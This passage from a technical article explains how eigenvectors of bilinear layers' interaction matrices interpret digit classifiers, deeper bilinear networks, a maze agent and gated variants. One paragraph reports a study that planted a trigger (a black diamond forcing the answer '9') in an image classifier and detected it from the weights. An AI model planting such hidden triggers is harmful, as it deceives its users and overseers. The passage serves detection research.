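The left side pairs the first stroke with the second and the third with the fourth. Each product on the right involves all four strokes. The scores alone give no reason to prefer either side.

### The choice of output direction

So far the interaction matrix itself has stayed the same, or nearly so. But the matrix for a class also contains something arbitrary. A classifier usually turns its scores sₖ into probabilities with the softmax function,

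pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Adding the same quantity r to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if r depends on the image, because the factor exp(r) cancels from the numerator and denominator. Adding the same symmetric matrix R to the interaction matrices of all ten digits therefore changes no probability for any image, since it adds xᵀRx to every score. If R is a multiple of the identity, only the eigenvalues shift, but any other R can change the eigenvectors and therefore the pictures.

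Suppose two classes have the scores x₁² and x₂², so the picture for each class shows one pixel. Adding 4x₁x₂ to both scores gives the matrices [[1, 2], [2, 0]] and [[0, 2], [2, 1]]. Their top eigenvectors are about (0.79, 0.62) and (0.62, 0.79), with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Both classes now seem to respond to a bright area covering both pixels, although the classifier assigns exactly the same probabilities as before.

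Subtracting one class from the other removes the shared part and leaves x₁² − x₂² in both versions. For this reason, Pearce and colleagues decomposed the True output minus the False output in the task with the handwritten 1, calling it "the only meaningful direction before the softmax". With ten digits, there are nine independent directions of this sort. The ten weights in each must add up to zero, which excludes the direction for a single digit.

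In a small language model, Pearce and colleagues decomposed the output for the word "swim" and found eigenvectors that responded to grammatical features that would suit any verb. They then subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs, including "run", "climb" and "eat". The new eigenvectors were more specific to swimming. One responded to aquatic animals as the subject of the sentence, and a negative eigenvector responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles.

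We could do the same for digits by subtracting the average of all ten interaction matrices from each. This removes any shared matrix R and still gives one set of pictures per digit. Subtracting one digit's matrix from another's shows something narrower, such as what separates a 5 from a 6, but there are 45 pairs, and the picture of a 5 depends on which digit it is compared with.

A third option is to let the weights choose the output directions. The higher-order singular value decomposition, with which Pearce and colleagues found the contrast between vertical and horizontal strokes, splits the layer's array of weights B into a sum:

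B = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ ⊗ Qᵢ

Each uᵢ is an output direction, with one number per digit. Each Qᵢ is an interaction matrix that those digits share, and σᵢ is its strength. Each Qᵢ has its own eigenvectors, which can be viewed as images.

| Output direction | Sets of pictures for ten digits | Effect of adding R to every digit |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | 10 | Can change the pictures |
| One digit minus the average of all ten | 10 | None |
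| One digit minus another | 45 | None |
| Shared directions from the decomposition | Up to 10 | Can change the directions and pictures |

The two-class example shows what can go wrong in the last row. For the scores x₁² and x₂², the two strengths are equal, so the decomposition could return any pair of output directions at right angles. Adding 4x₁x₂ to both scores changes the strengths to about 4.1 and 1, and the stronger direction raises both scores equally. This is the only direction that has no effect on the probabilities, yet the decomposition ranks it first. Subtracting the average matrix beforehand prevents this.

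The ten digits in the real network don't seem to have shared a large matrix, so the single-digit pictures are probably not badly distorted. If the shared matrix had been much larger than the differences between digits, the strongest direction would have given all ten digits weights of the same sign, but it gave vertical and horizontal digits opposite signs. This evidence is indirect. Comparing the size of the average matrix with the sizes of the ten originals would settle the question.

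In these shared pictures, the sign of an eigenvalue can only be interpreted together with the digit weights in uᵢ. Flipping the signs of both uᵢ and Qᵢ leaves the decomposition unchanged but flips the sign of every eigenvalue of Qᵢ, so the same vertical strokes can appear among either the positive or the negative eigenvectors.

### Reasons to prefer the eigenvectors

Of all these possibilities, eigenvectors give the best approximation to the interaction matrix for a given number of terms, provided the largest terms are kept. In the example 4x₁² + x₂², dropping the smaller eigenvector term leaves an error of 1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the missing matrix. Dropping either of the rotated terms leaves an error of 2.5. The random rotations of Unit 4 have the same drawback because they spread the output over many terms of similar size, leaving no short list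 of patterns to draw.

However, a short description need not consist of the right parts. The product x₁x₂ has two equally good best one-term approximations, ¼(x₁ + x₂)² and −¼(x₁ − x₂)². The first responds when only one stroke is present, but the product does not. The advantage of keeping the top eigenvector also nearly vanishes when eigenvalues are close. For the matrix with 1.02 and 1 on its diagonal, keeping the top eigenvector leaves an error of 0.996, while keeping 1.02x₁² leaves an error of 1.0001.

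Well-separated eigenvectors are also stable. A standard result in matrix theory, the Davis–Kahan theorem, implies that when the weights change slightly, the sine of the angle by which an eigenvector turns is at most

2 × (size of the change) / (gap to the nearest other eigenvalue)

where the size of the change is its largest absolute eigenvalue. For a gap of 0.2 and a change of 0.01, the limit is 0.1, or about 6 degrees. For a gap of 0.02 it is 1, which rules out nothing. Printing the gap beside each picture would let readers judge for themselves. Stability of this kind protects against small changes in the matrix, but it is no help against the other exact sums of squares.

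Training itself may also favour such directions. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* analyses a learned matrix that gradient descent pulls towards a target matrix. If the weights start small, the learned matrix lines up with the target's singular vectors, which for a symmetric matrix are its eigenvectors. Each direction then grows at its own rate, independently of the others. In that setting, the eigenvectors describe how the network learns as well as providing a convenient way to rewrite its matrix. However, the analysis assumes a loss that penalises errors in every entry of the matrix equally. A digit classifier's loss depends on the images, in which some pixels are nearly always dark and neighbouring ones are bright together, so the argument may not apply there.

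### Subspaces in place of single patterns

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they looked for the stimuli that make a nerve cell fire. In spike-triggered covariance analysis, they present random stimuli, collect the ones that precede the cell's electrical impulses (spikes), and compare the covariance matrix of those stimuli with that of all the stimuli. The eigenvectors with unusual eigenvalues are directions in which the stimulus affects the cell.

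Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, describe a cell's probability of firing as a function φ(k₁·s, k₂·s, …) of the stimulus s filtered by a few filters k₁, k₂, …. The analysis is meant to find the relevant subspace, which contains all linear combinations of these filters. It does not determine the individual filters, because any other set that spans the same subspace gives the same probabilities once φ changes to match.

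*Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* calls the eigenvectors a "concise abstract description" of what a cell responds to. It notes that some researchers force the eigenvectors to be at right angles to the average stimulus before a spike and others don't, but the choice made no difference in its own data.

Eigenvectors can span the right subspace without revealing the mechanism. *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells* reports covariance analyses of the currents entering 13 retinal cells. For each cell, two eigenvectors spanned a plane that largely contained the average stimulus pattern at both high and low contrast. A model built on that plane predicted the currents nearly as well as the paper's preferred model, in which one signal divides another, but the two eigenvectors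 alone would have given no reason to consider division.

For a digit classifier, reporting a subspace means grouping eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close together and describing the group as a whole. A subspace is harder to draw than a vector, but one way is to square the entries of each projected pattern in the group and add them up pixel by pixel. The picture stays the same however the eigenvectors rotate within the subspace, but it no longer shows which pixels work together and which oppose each other.

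One can also start from a guess, such as that a group contains a detector for a left-leaning stroke. To test it, one would draw that detector and compute the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace. This share doesn't depend on which eigenvectors the computer returned. For functions with an optimal stimulus, Berkes and Wiskott also mark out the cone of stimuli within the subspace that produce more than 80 per cent of the maximum output. The cone is wider in directions that matter less to the function.

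### Patterns shared between classes

A single interaction matrix can't reveal which of its many exact decompositions a network uses, but several matrices together sometimes can. Suppose that two classes use the same two detectors in different proportions:

s₁ = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)² and s₂ = x₁² + 2(x₁ + x₂)²

The eigenvectors of the first class point along (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, −0.85), and those of the second point in slightly different directions. None of them matches a detector. However, s₂ − s₁ is (x₁ + x₂)², and s₂ − 2s₁ is −x₁². Subtracting any other multiple of s₁ from s₂ leaves two squared terms, so the two classes together determine both detectors, even though the detectors are not at right angles.

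A stack of matrices is a third-order tensor. A matrix has many decompositions into simple terms, but a tensor often has only one. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) uses Kruskal-type uniqueness theorems for tensors to show when a network's outputs determine its weights. This depends on the layer widths and the degree of the activation function, which is the power to which each unit raises its input.

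Squaring leaves a network's weights unusually ambiguous. The sum x₁² + x₂² stays the same when x₁ and x₂ are replaced with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, whereas the same replacement turns x₁³ + x₂³ into about 0.71x₁³ + 2.12x₁x₂², a different function. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) proves that for typical activation polynomials of sufficiently high degree, in networks without biases, the only freedom left is to reorder the units of a layer, remove units that do nothing and merge duplicates. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) studies networks in which each layer adds its result to its input, and a central theorem requires a degree of at least three, which excludes squaring.

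Pearce and colleagues suggest applying dictionary learning to the whole tensor of a bilinear layer. All the classes would then share one list of patterns, with each class using only a few, and the patterns would not have to be at right angles to each other. They have not published such a dictionary for the digit classifiers.

The closest existing work builds dictionaries for the activity inside language models. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) makes every entry a product of two dot products, so a feature that needs two things at once takes up a single entry. Dooms and colleagues later compared three kinds of entry: single squared dot products, weighted sums of a few squares from a shared list, and unrestricted quadratic functions. Their dictionaries contained different entries depending on which kind they chose. Dictionary learning thus replaces the assumption of right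 angles with an assumption about what a simple feature looks like. For strokes that overlap and recur in several digits, assuming a short shared list is arguably more natural than assuming right angles.

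## Deeper networks and other activation functions

The eigenvectors of a single interaction matrix account for a class's whole score only if the network has one bilinear layer. Most networks in use have many layers, and few of them are bilinear. Researchers have tried to extend the pictures to deeper networks and to other activation functions. The pictures remain exact with more layers, but not with a different activation function.

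### Decomposing one layer at a time

Suppose a digit classifier has two bilinear layers. The first turns the embedded image x into a vector h of 300 numbers, the second multiplies combinations of these numbers in pairs, and the classification head turns the results into scores. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues decompose such a network from the output backwards:

1. Form the second layer's interaction matrix for a class, such as the digit 6, and compute its eigenvalues μⱼ and eigenvectors rⱼ.
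2. Use each rⱼ as an output direction for the first layer. The intermediate value zⱼ = rⱼ·h is a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs, so it has an interaction matrix of its own.
3. Compute the eigenvalues λⱼᵢ and the eigenvectors of each of these matrices.
4. Project these eigenvectors through the embedding to get the patterns gⱼᵢ.

The second layer gives the score as a sum of squares, Σⱼ μⱼzⱼ², and the first layer gives each zⱼ as another sum of squares. Together they make

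score = Σⱼ μⱼ [Σᵢ λⱼᵢ(gⱼᵢ·p)²]²

This is a fourth-degree polynomial in the pixels, and it is still exact. In a network without biases, every term has degree four, so doubling an image's brightness multiplies its scores by 16.

However, the patterns no longer contribute separately, because squaring zⱼ multiplies their activations together. In the small example

(x₁² − x₂²)² = x₁⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴

brightening the second pixel lowers the output if the first pixel is brighter and raises it if the first pixel is darker. The effect of one pattern therefore depends on the others that share its second-layer eigenvector.

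The number of patterns also grows quickly with depth. At width 300, each class has 300 second-layer eigenvectors, and each of those has 300 first-layer eigenvectors. That makes 90,000 patterns per class, or 900,000 for all ten digits. The patterns for one class contain 27 million numbers before projection, although they all come from a first layer with 180,000 weights. A third layer would increase the count to 27 million patterns per class.

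Pearce and colleagues suggest using the sizes of the eigenvalues to find the important branches, but they expect the full method to be useful mainly for toy models. On their web page about the method, they call it feasible only for shallow networks. In the ICLR paper, they instead take the output directions for deeper language models from sparse autoencoders.

### True 6s and lookalikes

In the two-layer digit network, Pearce and colleagues found that each digit typically has one prominent positive second-layer eigenvalue (P) and one prominent negative one (N). For each, they show the top three positive and top three negative first-layer eigenvectors. The pictures for the digit 6 fall into four groups.

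| Second-layer eigenvector | Positive first-layer eigenvectors | Negative first-layer eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| P | Sharp lines of a 6 | Vague shapes unlike a 6 |
| N | Sharp lines unlike a 6 | Vague shapes of a 6 |

The 9 has a similar arrangement, and Pearce and colleagues say it appears across the digits. They hypothesise that it helps the network separate true 6s from lookalikes. Matching the vague 6 shapes under N lowers the score. A true 6 would also match some of the sharp lines under P strongly enough to outweigh this penalty, while a lookalike would match them less strongly.

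The labels "positive" and "negative" in the table's headings depend on the arbitrary sign of the second-layer eigenvector r. Replacing r with −r reverses the sign of z and of the first-layer interaction matrix, so the positive and negative first-layer eigenvectors swap labels. The pictures stay the same, and so does the score, because the second layer squares z. In a single-layer network, reversing an eigenvector only swaps the colours in one picture, but reversing r here relabels 300 pictures.

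Pearce and colleagues do not say how they chose the signs of the second-layer eigenvectors or whether z is usually positive or negative on real images. They probably followed some convention for the signs, because the same arrangement would be unlikely to appear for many digits if the signs were arbitrary.

The usual sign of z determines whether a pattern raises or lowers the score. An image that matches the vague 6 shapes makes z for N more negative. This lowers the score if z is already below zero, as the hypothesis requires, but raises it if z is above zero, because z then moves towards zero.

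Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. The score is z² for P minus z² for N, and the four middle columns give each group's total activation, without its sign.

| Image | 6 lines | Non-6 shapes | Non-6 lines | 6 shapes | z for P | z for N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Blurry lookalike | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 | −¾ |
| Lookalike with another digit's lines | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
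| Unrelated digit | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

The true 6 and the blurry lookalike behave as Pearce and colleagues suggest. But the other lookalike gets no penalty, because its non-6 lines cancel its 6 shapes. The unrelated digit scores as high as the true 6, because squaring removes the minus sign from its −2. A trained network must avoid most such mistakes, either because real images produce different activations or because the other branches correct them, but the pictures don't show which.

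Whatever the sign convention, the pictures show which patterns oppose each other. Under P, sharp 6 lines oppose vague non-6 shapes. Testing the rest of the hypothesis requires measurements, such as plots of z for P and for N over all the 6s and over the other digits that score highest as a 6. The hypothesis would have real support if z for N is well below zero for most of those other digits, and switching off that branch makes the network classify more of them as 6s.

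### Deep networks with biases

Biases let a deep network avoid much of this complexity. With a fixed 1 appended to its input, a bilinear layer can pass a number on unchanged by multiplying it by 1. A network with L layers can then contain terms of every degree up to 2ᴸ, whereas without biases all its terms have degree 2ᴸ. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) used biases in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* because many real problems depend on low-degree terms.

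They trained a network with three bilinear layers and an embedding of width 256 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that is harder than MNIST. The network classified about 85 per cent of the test images correctly. Its full tree would have more than 16 million patterns per class, so Dooms and colleagues simplified the network first, in three steps:

- Starting from the pixels, they rewrote each layer as a map with orthonormal rows and moved the remainder into the next layer. This removes the stretching between layers, which can make a large eigenvalue look more important than it is.
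- Working back from the output, they found the directions at each level that carry the most weight in the network as a whole.
- They then discarded the weakest directions.

Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70 per cent of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90 per cent with a small drop in accuracy. Decomposing each layer on its own did not reveal this, as it gave an effective number of dimensions between 83 and 229 at the four levels of the network, compared with 2 to 13 when they took the whole network into account. The whole-network method bounds the error in the network's coefficients, but they leave a bound on the loss to future work.

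In the first two layers, products with the constant 1 made up about 90 per cent of the norm of the interaction matrices. Such products are linear, so these layers mostly add up weighted inputs. Dooms and colleagues therefore decomposed only the last layer and traced its eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. This gives one list of patterns per digit instead of a tree.

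The pictures resemble those from MNIST. The first positive pattern is often a typical example of the digit, and the second is often its most prominent stroke. The negative patterns for the 5 show a stroke that closes its top part, which would make it look like a 9. For a 3 that resembled a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect belonged to the 9, but many smaller negative features lowered the score for the 9 to slightly below that of the 3.

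Linear tracing is an approximation, and Dooms and colleagues do not report how closely scores computed from the traced patterns match the network's own scores. It probably works here because the network makes little use of its depth, as the accuracies they report suggest.

| Network | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

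Going from one bilinear layer to three gains only 1.6 percentage points, whereas a purely linear model reaches 23 per cent. A single quadratic layer can therefore achieve most of the network's performance. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with more complex interactions between layers to be harder to interpret. The shortcut would not help with the two-layer MNIST network either, because without biases its first layer has no constant to multiply by and can't pass anything on linearly.

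In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compute the similarity of two deep networks layer by layer, without using the tree. They also avoid listing the polynomial coefficients, since a fourth-degree polynomial in 300 inputs can have about 344 million distinct ones. Their measure compares the functions the networks compute, so flipping the sign of a second-layer eigenvector doesn't change the similarity.

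In one test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on SVHN and then taught it to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. It did so 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on the training and test images without a diamond remained at 85 and 81 per cent. They scored each similarity measure by how much higher it rated pairs of saved networks from the same side of this change than pairs from opposite sides. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a difference of only 0.09, while the weight-based measure gave 0.24 for the whole network and 0.43 for the digit 9 alone. This measure can therefore show which class has changed, but not which strokes or pixels are responsible. The image networks in these tests had only one layer, and the deeper network they studied was a language model.

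### Bilinear convolutions in a maze

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) makes convolutional layers bilinear by replacing each filter and its ReLU with two filters and multiplying their outputs. Agents with these layers learned to play four simple video games by trial and error. They did about as well as similar ReLU agents, and sometimes better.

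If a filter covers K by K positions and n channels (the separate maps of numbers that a layer receives), its input patch is a vector with nK² entries. The interaction matrix has nK² rows, and its eigenvectors, which Oozeer and colleagues call eigenfilters, have the same shape as the filters. The same eigenfilters apply at every position, so a digit classifier of this type would not need separate copies of a stroke detector at different heights, as the fully connected networks seem to.

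After the first layer, the channels no longer correspond to pixel colours, so an eigenfilter is a stack of small maps over internal quantities and cannot be interpreted directly as an image. Oozeer and colleagues therefore drew the places where an eigenfilter responds to a given maze.

Their agent plays a mouse looking for cheese. To find a meaningful output direction, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect from the agent's internal activity whether cheese was at one position in the maze. The training data were 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without, and the probe reached about 99 per cent accuracy at several layers. They then split the probe's weights into components, each combining a direction across channels with a map of positions, and decomposed the preceding bilinear layer along the strongest channel direction.

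The top positive eigenfilter responds to many things but most strongly to the cheese. The top negative one reduces the response to the other things without eliminating the response to the cheese. Pearce and colleagues suspect this kind of cancellation between the 1 and the 4, and here the activation maps show it directly. However, this component accounts for only 30 per cent of the variance in the probe's weights, and 16 components are needed to reach 90 per cent.

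Oozeer and colleagues also removed all but the top eigenfilters for each output channel. With two per channel, the agent performed as well as before. This was guaranteed because each channel is a single hidden unit, the product of two filters, so its interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues and keeping two removes nothing. With only one per channel, the agent took longer to solve the mazes.

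A test on the last fully connected layer is more informative, because each of the agent's actions combines many hidden units. The spectrum has many sizeable eigenvalues, but keeping only the top eigenvector for each action preserved a success rate of nearly 100 per cent.

Oozeer and colleagues found it hard to interpret the layers without data, and the images that most activated an eigenvector were usually uninformative. The agent also contains max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Max-pooling isn't a polynomial, so an exact tree of eigenvectors can't extend through these layers to the pixels.

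### A signed and shrunken gate

*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, by Abohwo and Mosen, takes a different approach. They wanted a layer that trains better than a bilinear one but still has readable eigenvectors. The layer computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), where σ changes each number t to

σ(t) = sgn(t)(|t| − c)/(1 + s|t|)

Here sgn(t) is the sign of t, c is 0.01, and s (which Abohwo and Mosen write as λ) is 0.5. σ(t) usually has the same sign as t, and the denominator shrinks large values so that σ(t) stays between −2 and 2. When c and s are both zero, σ(t) equals t and the layer is bilinear.

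Abohwo and Mosen follow the bilinear procedure and decompose the interaction matrices built from W and V. But those matrices describe a layer without σ, so the sum of the eigenvector terms no longer equals the layer's output.

| t | Without σ: t² | With σ: tσ(t) | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 66% |
| 4 | 16 | 5.3 | 33% |
| 10 | 100 | 16.7 | 17% |

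Strong responses shrink by a larger proportion than weak ones, so the eigenvectors no longer describe the layer up to a constant factor, as they would if every response shrank by the same proportion. This can change which class wins. Suppose one class has a single unit with t = 4, and another has four units with t = 1.9. The eigenvector terms give 16 and 14.4, but the layer's actual outputs are 5.3 and 7.4, so the second class wins.

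Each unit's share depends on the image, so we have to run the layer to find it. Sharkey raised the same objection to ReLU layers, but the problem is milder with σ because the shares change gradually instead of jumping between zero and one.

The evidence that the eigenvectors remain meaningful is their similarity to those of bilinear layers. Averaged over five runs, the cosine similarity was at least 0.95 for the most important eigenvectors and never below 0.5. The highest figures exceed the 0.8 to 0.9 that Pearce and colleagues found between bilinear networks from different training runs. This may be because the paired networks started from the same random weights, but Abohwo and Mosen do not say. Similar eigenvectors show that the two layers learned similar weights, but not that those weights have the same effect once σ is applied.

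Abohwo and Mosen do not test that effect. They report no accuracy after truncation and no comparison between the sum of the eigenvector terms and the network's scores. A simple check would be to train the network with σ, remove σ without further training, and count how many answers change. If few change, the eigenvectors would still be a good approximate account of the network's decisions.

Despite its name, the signed activation doesn't give the colours in a picture a fixed meaning. Apart from the exact value zero, σ(−t) = −σ(t), so in a layer without biases

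(W(−x)) ⊙ σ(V(−x)) = (−Wx) ⊙ (−σ(Vx)) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)

The layer treats x and −x alike, just as a bilinear layer does. A ReLU in place of σ would break this symmetry.

The gain in accuracy on MNIST is negligible, from 97.80 per cent with bilinear layers to 97.85, or five images in 10,000. The gain on Fashion-MNIST is larger, from 84.6 to 86.2 per cent. These figures are averages over five runs of two-layer networks, but the eigenvectors come from one-layer networks, so the experiments don't show readable patterns and better accuracy in the same network.

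A gated layer can also be converted into a bilinear one. Many language models use the gate t·sigmoid(βt) with β = 1, which becomes linear when β is zero. Pearce and colleagues set β to zero in TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and continued training. After 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the converted model's validation loss was 2.35 and still falling, compared with 2.29 for the original architecture after 105 million tokens of the same data. The eigenvectors of the converted layers are exact. They warn, however, that the conversion may change the model's knowledge and internal circuits unpredictably, so the eigenvectors might not describe the original model.
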